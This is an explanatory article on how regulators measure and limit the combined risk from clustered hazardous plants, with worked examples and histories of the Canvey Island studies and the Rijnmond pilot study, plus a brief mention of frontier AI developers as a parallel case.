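# Cumulative risk from clustered hazardous plants: Canvey Island, Rijnmond and the comparison with frontier AI developers

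## How the risks of several plants are measured and added

In the regulation of hazardous industry, cumulative risk is the total risk that several installations impose on the same people. Where refineries, chemical works and gas terminals with different owners stand side by side, this total can be high even if every plant is within its own limit. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned studies of such a cluster at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and they were published in 1978 and 1981. Dutch authorities studied another cluster at about the same time, in the Rijnmond area near Rotterdam. A similar question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if a failure at any of them could harm the same public.

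A family might live close enough to three plants to be harmed by an accident at any of them. One firm stores chlorine, a second liquefied petroleum gas and a third ammonia. Each can show that its plant meets the regulator's limit on the risk a plant may impose on anyone living nearby, but the family is exposed to all three risks at once. Whether that exposure is too high depends on how the three figures combine, and on whether the limit applies to each plant separately or to the family's total risk.

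### Risk to one person and risk to many

Specialists use "risk" more narrowly than most people do. *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992) recommends keeping the word for the likelihood of a specified undesired event. If the hazard is a tank of chlorine, for example, the risk is the chance that it harms somebody in a stated way within a year.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident at the source or sources under study kills a person at a given place. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives the formula for one kind of accident as IR = P_f × P_d|f, where P_f is the yearly probability of the accident and P_d|f is the probability that the accident, if it happens, kills the person there. P_d|f depends on distance, wind and whether people are indoors. If a release happens once in 10,000 years and would kill someone at a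 particular house one time in twenty, the individual risk there from that release is 5 in a million per year. Since a plant can fail in many ways, the analyst calculates this product for every significant accident and adds the results.

A risk contour is a line on a map joining places with the same individual risk. Planners use contours to decide where houses may go. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026), written for Norway's civil protection directorate, uses them this way. Our house could lie outside each firm's contour but inside the contour for all three plants together.

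Risk figures from different firms can be meaningfully added only if they measure the same thing. Dutch practice calculates the risk to an unprotected person who never leaves the spot, while HSE's planning advice has used the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would kill susceptible people and injure or distress most others.

Societal risk, which Dutch policy calls group risk, is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. It can be high even where every individual risk is low. For example, each shopper at a supermarket near a hazardous site spends so little time there that their own risk is tiny, but the building is full of people, so a major accident could kill many of them.

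Analysts usually present societal risk as an FN curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. To draw it, they list the possible accidents and the deaths each would cause, then for every N add the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the graph, usually of the form F = C/N^α. With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, while with α = 2 they must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters. The curve does not show where the risk is located, so it cannot replace the map of individual risk.

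HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes tolerable from acceptable risk. People will live with a tolerable risk for its benefits, provided someone controls it and keeps it under review. An acceptable risk is one they will take more or less as it stands. In the tolerable range, British law requires operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means paying for a further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. For members of the public, HSE put the top of that range at 1 in 10,000 per year from any single large plant, and the bottom at 1 in a million. In 2025 HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

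### Adding the risks

Suppose the plants have yearly probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of causing an accident that kills the person at the house. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). For n independent sources of equal risk p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When the probabilities are small, plain addition gives almost the same answer. Three sources at 1 in 1,000 each give 0.002997 by the formula and 0.003 by addition. The difference comes from the rare years with two accidents, which addition counts twice. At p = 0.3 addition is no longer accurate, giving 0.9 where the formula gives 0.657. Risks from hazardous plants are normally so far below that level that adding them introduces very little error.

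Independence between the sources is often doubtful, but a rough answer does not require it. However the sources are linked, the chance of at least one accident lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. The largest risk is a lower bound because that accident alone is enough, and the sum is an upper bound because it counts cases with several accidents more than once.

The combined FN curve for three plants is the sum of their frequencies at each N, F₁(N) + F₂(N) + F₃(N). *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) applies this rule to two systems. The deaths are not added, because the plants have separate accidents. If two plants could each kill 100 people, an accident of that size is more frequent than with one plant, but it still kills 100 people.

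Expected deaths can also be added, both at one place and across places. In *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards*, Marshall used this to check risk estimates. Marshall assumed that each of the world's roughly 1,000 major chlorine installations had 4,000 people within reach, and that each person's risk of death was 1 in a million per year. This gives 4 public deaths a year worldwide. The historical record suggested fewer than one, so even an individual risk that sounded very low was probably an overestimate.

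### Three invented plants

Let the limit on individual risk be 10 in a million per year, and let the limit line for societal risk be F = 0.01/N. This line passes through the point of 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) proposed for a single major industrial activity. The rest of the line is an assumption. Each plant can have a smaller accident that kills 10 people close to the fence and does not reach the house, or a larger one that kills 100 and may reach the house. All frequencies in the table are per million years.

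| | Smaller accidents (10 deaths) | Larger accidents (100 deaths) | Chance that a larger accident kills a person at the house | Individual risk at the house | F at N = 10 | F at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, chlorine | 240 | 60 | 0.10 | 6 | 300 | 60 |
| Plant B, petroleum gas | 250 | 50 | 0.16 | 8 | 300 | 50 |
| Plant C, ammonia | 260 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 300 | 40 |
| All three | 750 | 150 | | 16 | 900 | 150 |
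| Limit | | | | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

Every plant passes both tests. Plant B comes closest to the individual limit, at 8 in a million against a limit of 10, and plant A comes closest to the societal limit, at 60 against 100. But the cluster fails both tests when the same limits are applied to the total, even though no firm has broken a rule or miscalculated. The person at the house faces a total risk of 16 in a million. The combined FN curve stays under the limit line at 10 deaths but crosses it at 100, and one crossing is enough to fail.

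### Domino effects and common causes

The table assumes that an accident at one plant never causes an accident at another. In a real cluster, an explosion at one plant may rupture a tank at the next, which engineers call a domino effect. If one in ten of plant B's smaller explosions broke open plant A's chlorine store, there would be 25 more large chlorine releases per million years. Each of these explosions would kill about 110 people instead of 10, which raises N. F would also rise, with the frequency of accidents killing 100 or more people going from 150 to 175 per million years. At the house, the extra chlorine would raise the risk by 2.5 in a million, to a total of 18.5.

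That is more than 16, the sum that was supposed to be the upper limit. The sum is an upper limit only if each plant's figure includes accidents that start at a neighbouring plant. A firm that studies only its own equipment will leave these out, so the sum of the firms' figures can understate the total. In this example, plant A would still pass with the domino accidents included, at 8.5 in a million for the house and 85 on the FN curve.

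A common cause, by contrast, is one event, such as an earthquake or a flood, that makes several supposedly separate systems fail. Suppose that 10 of the larger accidents per million years at plant A, and 10 at plant B, are really the same 10 earthquakes. The plants' own figures are still complete, but there are fewer separate disasters, so F at 100 deaths falls from 150 to 140. However, 10 of those disasters now kill about 200 people each, a size that appears on no single plant's curve. The shared cause therefore makes the worst case much worse, while expected deaths stay at 0.0225 a year.

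A shared cause of failure can be a design fault as well as a physical event. In discussing back-up systems inside a nuclear plant, HSE pointed out that duplicating a component gives no protection against a design fault, because every copy has the same fault. Using different designs helps, but less than one might hope when the task is complex. Experiments with software suggested that designers working independently on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes. The same reasoning applies to neighbouring plants that use the same valve, contractor or control program.

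### Should the total meet the same limit?

Evans and Verlander (1997) raised a serious objection to the test the three plants failed. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, they argued that judging risk by limit lines on FN curves leads to inconsistent results. If two systems are each just tolerable, the pair ought to be just tolerable too, so the limit for the pair must be the sum of the two limits. On that view, the line for our cluster should be three times as high, and the cluster passes easily.

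Doubling the limit line for two systems does not fully work either, as Evans and Høj show. Suppose one system kills 10 people once in ten years and another kills 100 once in a hundred years. Each exactly touches the line F = 1/N. Together they have accidents killing 10 or more people 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.1, so they fail the original line. Against a doubled line they use only 55 per cent of the allowance, although each system alone uses all of its own. Evans and Verlander would rather drop the line and minimise the average harm from accidents, with whatever weight society gives to large ones.

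The objection is strong when the limit represents the harm that a plant's benefits can justify, because three plants presumably bring more benefit than one. It is much weaker for individual risk, because that limit exists to keep any one person from carrying a disproportionate burden, and another firm moving in is no reason to raise it. Applying the limit to each owner separately also makes the result depend on who owns the plants. HSE's 2001 document counted all the chemical units that one company controls in one location as a single activity. If one company bought our three plants and ran them as one site, they would together fail a limit that each had passed alone, even though the plants themselves had not changed.

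### Ways to control a total

The mildest approach sets no limit on total risk and requires each operator to do whatever is reasonably practicable. This reduces risk wherever precautions are cheap, but how far depends on what they cost. It also works less well when operators count only their own share of the risk. HSE expects proportionately more spending where the risk is higher, yet plant B would base its spending on its own risk of 8 in a million, when the person at the house bears a total of 16 in a million. Ten plants that each impose a risk of just under 1 in a million could all fall in the region where HSE asks for no further improvement, even though their combined risk is nearly 1 in 100,000.

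A cap on each plant's risk is easy to enforce because the regulator needs only one firm's data at a time. But it limits the total risk only while the number of plants stays fixed. With a cap of 10 in a million per plant, three plants could impose a risk of 30 in a million on the house, and a fourth could raise it to 40.

Capping the sum protects the person at the house directly, but somebody then has to decide which plants must reduce their risk to bring the cluster down from 16 to 10. Equal shares of 3.3 would force cuts at plants A and B and leave plant C free to become more dangerous. Proportional cuts would take three-eighths off every plant, including C, which contributes least. If precautions are cheapest at plant B, it would be most efficient for B alone to cut its risk, from 8 to 2, perhaps with the others paying. If B was the last to arrive, the operators of A and C may argue that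 only 2 was left for it. HSE faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. In 1988 it suggested a limit for a whole programme, but in 1992 it preferred a limit for any one plant, partly because competing utilities might propose new stations one at a time.

A total can also be divided by formula. TU Delft's chapter starts from a national ceiling, E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β, where E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year, σ(N) is its standard deviation, k expresses aversion to large accidents and β is smaller for risks that people do not choose. Give each of N_a independent installations the limit line C/N². An installation sitting on that line has a variance of about N² × C/N², or simply C, and the variances of independent installations add to N_a × C. For rare, large accidents the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, which leaves

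C = (100β / (k√N_a))².

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 installations, C is 0.001. Twice as many installations would halve each one's allowance. The formula depends heavily on the assumption that installations fail independently. If a common cause made all 1,000 fail together, their standard deviations would add instead of their variances, and each installation's allowance would have to be a thousand times smaller.

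## The Canvey Island studies and the decisions that followed, 1974 to the 1980s

The Canvey study grew out of a planning dispute over two oil refineries. Canvey is a low-lying island on the Essex side of the Thames estuary. About 33,000 people lived there in the 1970s, and the only two roads off the island met at a single roundabout. Several companies already stored or processed gas, oil and chemicals on the island and the nearby mainland when two more, Occidental and United Refineries, received permission to build.

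### From two refineries to a study of the whole area

United Refineries had wanted to build on Canvey since the 1960s. In December 1965 the Minister of Housing and Local Government granted it permission on appeal, provided that construction began by the start of 1969. The company stripped soil and laid an access road, spending about £30,000 out of a possible £15 million. According to Estates Gazette's *United Refineries Ltd v Essex County Council*, the court accepted this as enough to meet the deadline. The company received another permission in 1973 but still did not start on the refinery itself. Occidental started work in 1972, but accounts differ on when and why it stopped. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, dates the halt to 1973, pending a review of the design. A minister later told Parliament that the oil crisis had stopped the work in 1975.

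Local councils and residents' groups objected to both refineries. On 1 April 1974 their member of Parliament, Bernard Braine, asked the Environment Secretary, Anthony Crosland, to revoke United Refineries' permission and to stop Occidental. Crosland replied only that he was considering the matter, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. Two months later an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people. In July Braine held up the business of the Commons overnight with a speech on the hazards at Canvey, and Crosland then ordered an exploratory inquiry into revoking United Refineries' permission.

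The inquiry sat on the island in February and March 1975, and the inspector recommended revocation. But one of the inquiry's assessors wanted a study of all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one installation would affect another, as a minister explained in the debate of 3 August 1978 (Hansard 1978). The government postponed its decision on the refinery and asked for that study.

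Until then the authorities had mostly dealt with one site at a time. Essex County Council licensed the island's gas terminal under a 1928 Act, and HSE enforced each operator's general safety duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In February 1976 Braine asked whether anyone had appraised the multiple risks at Canvey. He was told that HSE inspectors kept the hazards of the various installations under review (Hansard, 1976). HSE began the wider study two months later. When it published the results on 20 June 1978, the Employment Secretary, Albert Booth, called the inquiry the first of its kind in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

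### The plants, the hazards and the method

The study area stretched nine miles from Stanford-le-Hope in the west to Canvey in the east, and was two and a half miles across at its widest. Three of the installations were on the island: the British Gas Corporation's methane terminal and two tank farms, owned by Texaco and by London and Coastal Oil Wharves. On the mainland, Mobil had a refinery at Coryton and Shell had one at Shellhaven. Calor Gas filled gas bottles at Coryton, and Fisons made ammonium nitrate fertiliser at Stanford-le-Hope.

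The methane terminal imported liquefied natural gas (LNG), natural gas cooled to about −162 °C to reduce it to one six-hundredth of its normal volume. Hansard (1978) contains a detailed description from a February debate. About 50 shipments of around 12,000 tonnes each arrived from Algeria every year. British Gas kept the liquid in tanks above ground and in four unlined pits, each 130 feet wide and deep, where only frozen earth contained it. Engineers had expected the frozen zone around the pits to stop growing when it was about 100 feet thick, but it had reached 120 to 130 feet and was still advancing by about 6 feet a year. In 1977 British Gas therefore installed a barrier of hot-water pipes to keep it away from the tanks. Braine told the House that 23,600 people lived within two kilometres.

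John Dunster, HSE's deputy director general, summarised the study two years later in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dunster (1980), in *Un organisme réglementaire face au concept de risque*, listed five main hazards, all of them large releases:

- **Ammonia**, a toxic gas that could drift from the fertiliser works and from Shell's ammonia plant.
- **Hydrofluoric acid**, also toxic, which refineries use in making high-octane petrol.
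- **LNG**, which would boil off into a flammable cloud.
- **Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG)**, mainly propane and butane, whose vapour is heavier than air and can explode.
- **Flammable liquids** from the tank farms and refineries, which could flow burning into nearby streets.

HSE gave most of the analysis to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which had experience calculating accident risks at nuclear plants. About 30 engineers, chemists and other specialists took part at various stages. They visited each plant, examined how it operated and asked what could go wrong. For accidents that could cause multiple casualties, they estimated the yearly probability of each and how many people would be hurt. They also studied dangerous cargoes moving through the area by road, rail, pipeline and ship.

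The team had little existing work to draw on. According to a passage Braine read to the Commons, none of the companies had systematically examined the few serious accidents that might harm people in the surrounding community. Lees (1982) thought it significant that HSE, rather than industry, had carried out the assessment, and found British companies hesitant to publish numerical assessments of this kind.

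Domino effects were central to the study. HSE's instructions, quoted in a written answer in Hansard (1978), were to determine the overall risks from "any possible major interactions" between existing or proposed installations. One possible interaction was an explosion in a process plant throwing a fragment through the wall of Fisons' spherical ammonia tank. The same instructions excluded everyday air pollution, which residents had repeatedly complained about.

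HSE asked the team to err on the side of pessimism where it was unsure. Dunster thought this was unlikely to have exaggerated either the probabilities or the casualties by more than a factor of ten. Some of the uncertainty was about basic physics. British Gas experts believed that a cloud of LNG vapour could not explode in the open air, and wrote a paper on this for the study. HSE left the paper out of the published report, and a minister told Braine that including it would have been "inappropriate". Two years later Shell was still preparing experiments on Maplin Sands, further down the estuary, to find out whether such a cloud would explode or only burn.

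### The 1978 figures

Dunster took figures from the report for the risk to an individual living near the complex and for the frequency of accidents that kill more than 1,500 people. Both sets cover the whole cluster, and all the numbers in this table are per million years.

| | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, existing plants | 530 | 130 |
| Individual risk, existing and proposed plants | 920 | 140 |
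| Accidents killing over 1,500, existing plants | 1,700 | 300 |
| Accidents killing over 1,500, existing and proposed plants | 2,910 | 400 |

On the initial figures, a person near the existing plants had about one chance in 1,900 each year of dying in a major accident there. An accident killing more than 1,500 people would happen about once in 590 years. The proposed plants, which included the two new refineries and an extension to an existing one, would increase that to about once in 340 years.

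HSE nevertheless told residents that the plants would most likely never hurt anyone outside them. This is compatible with the figures, because even at 1,700 per million, the chance of a decade without an accident of that size is about 98 per cent. For the same reason, a good safety record at Canvey could neither confirm nor refute the estimates.

Improvements to the existing plants would reduce individual risk from 530 to 130 in a million. The proposed plants would have added 390 as originally designed, but would add only 10 with better designs. The total with everything built would be 140, about a quarter of the risk people already faced. Improving the existing plants would also reduce the frequency of accidents killing more than 1,500 people by 1,400 per million years. The new plants would add 100 with the better designs, compared with 1,210 under the original ones.

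Dunster wrote that HSE thought the initial level of risk had to be improved. But once HSE had identified the improvements, it concluded that the new plants and extensions did not pose enough risk to justify advising against them.

The total individual risk of 140 is about three-quarters lower than the original 530. But the existing plants alone would impose a risk of 130 after their own improvements, and the new plants would raise that by 8 per cent and the frequency of the largest accidents by a third. Comparing against the improved plants seems fairer, because the law already required operators to do whatever was reasonably practicable, so residents were entitled to the improvements whether or not anybody built a refinery. Both increases are also differences between rounded numbers. If HSE rounded individual risk to the nearest 10, the true increase in that risk could have been anywhere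 from almost nothing to almost 20.

HSE had no numerical standard for judging either total. Dunster explained that it had not proposed general criteria for accepting risk and mostly worked case by case. Canvey's improved total of 130 in a million was above the limit of 100 in a million that HSE later set for a single large plant, but that total came from several plants and was deliberately pessimistic.

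### What each firm had to do

HSE listed works and further studies for particular sites. It did not set a target for the total and divide it up, and no firm received a numerical allowance. The main items that ministers and Braine described to Parliament were these:

| Operator | What HSE asked for |
|---|---|
| British Gas | Empty the LPG pipeline and take it out of service; reduce the risk from storing and unloading LNG and LPG |
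| Texaco; London and Coastal Oil Wharves | Enlarge the containment walls around their tank farms |
| Fisons | Analyse the danger to the ammonia sphere from flying fragments and from a railway accident |
| Fisons and Shell | Analyse how their ammonia plants operated and could be shut off, and assess their emergency plans |
| Mainland refineries | Install water sprays to dilute any escape of hydrogen fluoride |
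| Port of London Authority | Enforce a speed limit of 8 knots in the estuary |
| Occidental and United Refineries, if they built | Provide a new pipeline for transferring LPG; at Occidental, install water sprays on the unit using hydrofluoric acid |

A firm could either carry out the works or show that another method would be equally safe. HSE was satisfied that it could compel firms under the 1974 Act if necessary. A firm's burden therefore depended on which precautions were available at its plant and what they cost, and had no fixed relation to its share of the risk.

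British Gas was by far the clearest case of an operator with a large share of the risk. According to a passage of the report that Braine quoted, its activities accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing installations, and were expected to account for about the same share after the improvements. The terminal's risk and the combined risk from the other plants would therefore fall by roughly the same proportion. If the one-third share applied to individual risk, the terminal's would fall from about 177 in a million to 43, and that of all the other plants together from 353 to 87. These cuts resulted from a list of engineering works rather than an agreement to cut proportionally.

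HSE seriously doubted whether British Gas should keep so much liquefied gas at Canvey, but it did not think any existing installation had to close, provided its discussions with the firms ended satisfactorily.

No single authority took charge of the total risk. In July 1978 Braine asked the Prime Minister which department would co-ordinate safety works, planning applications and emergency plans. According to the reply (Hansard, 1978), HSE was responsible for securing improvements to plant, equipment and methods of operation. Planning decisions stayed with the local authorities and the Environment Secretary. Local authorities were also responsible for any new road off the island, and the Port of London Authority controlled shipping.

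Without a limit on total risk, a reduction could also be reversed. British Gas agreed in 1978 to empty the LPG pipeline. By July 1980, according to Hansard (1980), it had approached HSE about using the terminal to supply a plant at Beckton that would mix LPG with air to meet peak demand, which would have meant reopening the line. HSE had to approve the proposal, but would be judging it on its own, with no cluster-wide limit to compare it with.

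### Braine's objections and the government's reply

The report did not reassure islanders. About a thousand people came to a public meeting with its authors in late June 1978, and Braine wrote to the Prime Minister that the authors had completely failed to convince them. In July, Castle Point District Council declared its opposition to any refinery on Canvey. In the Commons on 3 August, Braine welcomed the safety works but attacked HSE's method of measuring the risk and its conclusion about the refineries.

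Braine complained that averages hid the risk to the people in most danger. By his account, the report estimated that people in the area were three times more at risk than people elsewhere in the country. He pointed out that this was an overall figure for an area nine miles long. He argued that a family beside the gas terminal must face far more risk than someone two miles away, and guessed that the difference was about tenfold.

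An average of 130 in a million is consistent with differences of that size. If one tenth of the population faced a risk of 1,000 in a million and everyone else faced about 33, the average would still be 130.

Guy Barnett, the junior environment minister who replied, said that the team had assessed specific parts of the area. Five were on Canvey, all fairly close to the island's three installations. Figures for five districts are better than one figure for nine miles, but a few houses in a district can still face much higher risk than the rest. Braine asked again for a fresh assessment of the homes nearest the terminal, but Barnett did not promise one. A map of risk contours would have shown the risk at those homes.

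Braine called the acceptance of the refineries a "lunatic conclusion". The report had suggested that its proposed improvements could cut the existing risk by half and probably by three-quarters. He could not see how that justified adding two new hazards to a community that would still face more danger than most. He thought the residents should get the full benefit of the reduction, and that the government had no right to offset part of it by allowing new plants.

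Barnett stressed that HSE's acceptance depended on the companies building to its requirements and making safe arrangements for transferring LPG. He also pointed out that HSE did not decide planning cases and that opponents could put their argument to a reopened inquiry. He did not address the principle, which he said he could not discuss because the Environment Secretary still had to rule on the case.

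HSE's position has some merit. An extra risk of 10 in a million is small next to the existing 130, and refusing it would do little for anyone's safety if the existing plants stayed as they were. But the next applicant could make the same argument, and ten more such additions would raise the total from 140 to 240 in a million. HSE had no limit on the total risk and no rule against increasing it.

Braine also criticised the report for neglecting how people would behave in an emergency. Evacuating the island would take hours, and the report advised staying indoors with the windows shut in most of the disasters it considered. He asked for a periodic safety audit so that Parliament and residents could see whether the danger was falling. Barnett promised him and the local authorities regular progress reports.

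The government was slow to settle its own view, and ministers were still re-examining the situation at Canvey in April 1979 (Hansard, 1979).

### Failed alarms at the gas terminal

Events at the methane terminal soon showed how much the improved figures depended on working safety equipment. In early 1980 an electrical engineer who had recently left British Gas told HSE that the systems for preventing the above-ground LNG tanks from overfilling were defective. An overfilled tank could rupture and release a cloud of gas. Patrick Mayhew, a junior employment minister, described what the inspectors found in a debate on 8 May 1980 (Hansard, 1980).

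Each of the six tanks had four devices to indicate overfilling, but only two were proper alarms: a high-level alarm and a trip that cut off the flow of gas. The high-level alarm was not working on five of the six tanks, and nobody knew for how long. The trips were of an unreliable design, and the only way to test one was to open the tank or deliberately overfill it. British Gas was six months late in inspecting the inside of one tank and had been without a resident electrical engineer for five months.

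By 6 March British Gas had fitted new alarms, but it would not agree unconditionally to everything else HSE wanted. On 25 April HSE served three enforcement notices. One immediately lowered the maximum filling levels and required more frequent readings. Another gave British Gas until the end of July to install a continuous recorder and additional alarms. The last required two independent level indicators on each tank and a separate automatic cut-off. The indicators had to work on different physical principles, so that a single cause was less likely to disable both. British Gas had until 1 May 1981 to comply with this notice, and Hansard (1981) records that an inspector visited on that day and was satisfied.

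Braine objected that British Gas would take until 1981 to meet a reliability standard that HSE had recommended in 1978, and argued that the terminal should close if it could not comply sooner. Mayhew replied that HSE had no duty to eliminate all risk. He said it had to judge when enough had been done to minimise the chance of a major accident, and it believed the notices would achieve that.

The episode raises doubts about the 1978 calculation. HSE had just studied this terminal in more detail than the law normally required, and the terminal accounted for a third of the calculated total. Yet HSE learned about the broken alarms from a former employee. The estimate of the risk after improvements was a forecast that assumed competent maintenance, and nobody was continuously checking whether it held.

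HSE relied on persuasion almost everywhere else. Between June 1978 and October 1981 it served no other enforcement notices on the high-risk installations in Canvey and Thurrock, and it started one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981). To limit the number of people exposed, it also advised Castle Point in the autumn of 1978 not to grant new planning permissions within a kilometre of the terminal, where about 8,000 people already lived. This advice put part of the burden of controlling the risk on landowners and the council.

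### The critics and the second report

According to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, technical criticism of the 1978 report focused on its methods and the size of the risks it estimated. The consulting engineers Cremer and Warner wrote an analysis of the report, which Oyez Publishing released in 1980. *The Wider Implications of the Canvey Island Study* (Cohen and Davies, 1984) cites that analysis alongside HSE's publications.

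HSE commissioned further work and published *Canvey: A Second Report* in 1981. In May of that year, a minister explained that the report was meant to set out what had changed since the first one (Hansard, 1981). It also revised the method, and its risk estimates were rather lower.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* gives one of the new figures, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year (200 per million) that an accident at the Canvey complex would kill or seriously injure 1,500 or more people once the improvements were in place. HSE described this as a conservative estimate, more likely to be too high than too low.

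The closest figure from the first report is Dunster's 300 per million for the existing plants after improvements. If the two figures count the same kind of casualty, the estimate fell by a third. But Dunster's table is labelled as counting only deaths, while the later figure also includes serious injuries. If that label is exact, the estimated risk of death fell by more than a third.

The figure of 300 already assumed that the firms would carry out the works HSE had requested in 1978, so those works cannot explain the fall. The difference must come from changes in method, from further precautions such as those at the gas terminal, or from both. This matters for anyone who wants to enforce a limit on a cluster's total risk. Under a limit of 250 per million, Canvey would have failed in 1978 and passed in 1981, possibly only because the calculation was revised.

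HSE's later advisers used the second report to set the highest tolerable risk of large accidents, giving it more weight than its authors may have expected.

### What happened to the refineries and the terminal

In the summer of 1978, before the government had to decide, Occidental postponed its refinery indefinitely and withdrew a planning appeal (Hansard, 1978). Barnett said that the company had been reconsidering the commercial case. Britain's refineries were running at only 67 per cent of capacity, so there was little demand for another. HSE had been willing to accept the project, but the oil market stopped it. *The Northwick Village Project*, a local history page, describes a 1990 planning inquiry into building a village on the site, which had never been used.

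United Refineries still wanted to build, and the government reopened the inquiry into its permission in 1980. Michael Heseltine, by then Environment Secretary, announced the findings on 24 March 1981. According to Hansard (1981), the inspector broadly agreed with HSE about the level of risk and thought that the refinery would add comparatively little to it. But he thought it wrong to leave the methane terminal next to the refinery so close to people's homes unless someone could install a foolproof device to protect them.

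The inquiry into another company's new plant had raised doubts about British Gas's older terminal. Heseltine could not act on these directly, because the terminal had not been the subject of the inquiry and British Gas had not had to defend it. He ordered a full inquiry into whether to begin the legal procedure for closing it. The matter had reached the Prime Minister by then. The list of papers in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Oil refineries in Canvey Island and Thurrock area* (2011) includes a minute from Heseltine on the inspector's report and a Cabinet Office briefing, both from that month.

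Heseltine also postponed his decisions on United Refineries' permission and on an appeal by London and Coastal Oil Wharves, which wanted to develop its site near the terminal. Both firms had to wait for a ruling on a third firm's plant. This was the most direct case in the Canvey decisions of the risk from one operator holding up others. It happened through planning law, and HSE had never proposed it.

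The planning route was difficult because revoking a permission could oblige the district council, Castle Point, to compensate the company. Braine had warned in 1978 that the council could not possibly pay. When asked about the cost in 1981, Heseltine said that public safety would have to prevail and that the division of costs could be discussed later. A company that already held a permission was therefore in a much stronger position than one that was still applying, regardless of how much each would add to the total risk.

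British Gas was already reducing the terminal's stock. In March 1980 it had announced it would take the four frozen pits out of use. Heseltine expected this to take about two years, depending on when other storage became available, mainly on the Isle of Grain across the estuary. The inquiry into the rest of the terminal heard British Gas's evidence in early 1982. The inspector reported that September, and the Department of the Environment issued its statement on the terminal in May 1983, eight years after the first inquiry.

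Neither Occidental nor United Refineries ever refined oil on Canvey, and LNG imports to the island eventually ended. Calor later proposed to restart the imports, then withdrew the plan. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, reproduces a parliamentary debate about the proposal. Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents* lists two sites on the island that are still in the highest category of major-accident regulation. Each operator must produce a safety report on the risks from its own site.

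## The Rijnmond pilot study and the attempt to assess the whole area

The Canvey study inspired a much narrower Dutch study of the industry around Rotterdam. This pilot covered six selected installations, mainly to test methods for calculating risk, and gave no total for the area. Afterwards the authority that had commissioned it looked for cheaper methods that could cover every hazardous plant and add up the risks.

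### The area and its public authority

Rijnmond is the part of the Rhine delta between Rotterdam and the North Sea, about 15 by 40 kilometres. It had the largest harbour in the world and five oil refineries, which could process about 81 million tonnes a year. Shell, Gulf and Esso also had large petrochemical complexes there. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* puts the population at about one million, while Ale's *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023) puts it at about two million. Even the lower figure is 30 times the population of Canvey Island.

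Residents had reason to worry. In 1968 an explosion at Shell's works killed two people and damaged thousands of houses, and another explosion in 1974 caused extensive damage but no deaths. The Dutch company DSM part-owned the works at Flixborough and, according to Ale, insisted after the disaster there that nothing similar could happen in the Netherlands. In 1975 an explosion at DSM's plant in Beek killed 14 people. A Shell director made matters worse by saying that people could either accept the risk or be unemployed.

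In the same year, the Dutch were debating whether to let large LNG tankers into Rotterdam harbour. Some people predicted gas explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes how such predictions created a demand for figures.

The Rijnmond Public Authority brought together 23 municipalities centred on Rotterdam. Canvey had no equivalent body covering its whole cluster, but the Rijnmond authority had few powers beyond issuing guidelines and instructions. In 1976 it published a first note on industrial hazards, which industry strongly criticised. It then set up a steering committee of government and industry members, known as COVO, from the Dutch for "committee on the safety of local residents". The British consultants Cremer and Warner, who also wrote a critique of the Canvey report, carried out the analysis.

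### Six installations chosen as examples

Five of the six installations were storage facilities, holding acrylonitrile (a toxic, flammable liquid used to make plastics and fibres), ammonia, chlorine, LNG and propylene. The sixth was part of a refinery unit that removes sulphur from oil.

The Rijnmond Public Authority published the results in a 1982 book, *Risk Analysis of Six Potentially Hazardous Industrial Objects in the Rijnmond Area*. It had chosen the six installations to represent different materials and technologies, including toxic and flammable substances and storage under pressure or at very low temperature. This variety was sensible for a test of methods, because a technique that worked for chlorine might fail for LNG.

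The Rijnmond pilot study was a poor basis for measuring cumulative risk. HSE chose the Canvey installations because they threatened the same people, but the Rijnmond authority chose its six for other reasons. Even a sum of all six results would have left out most of the plants in the area, so it could not have been a measure of any resident's total risk.

### How Cremer and Warner calculated the risk

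The analysts in the pilot used what engineers called the classical method, in which they try to identify everything that could go wrong and calculate how likely and harmful each failure would be. They started with the ways an installation could release its contents. For example, a tank might burst, or a main pipe might break completely or leak at a joint. Analysts find such failures with checklists, inventories of hazardous materials and a systematic review of how the plant operates.

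A hole in a pipe can be any size, so analysts cannot analyse every possible failure separately. They choose representative cases and give each one the combined frequency of all the failures it stands for. A gap between the cases would leave out part of the risk, and an overlap would count part of it twice.

Cremer and Warner next estimated how often each failure would happen. They used data on past failures for ordinary equipment, and drew fault trees for accidents that happen only if protective systems also fail. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For example, if a tank is overfilled once in ten years and its automatic cut-off independently fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

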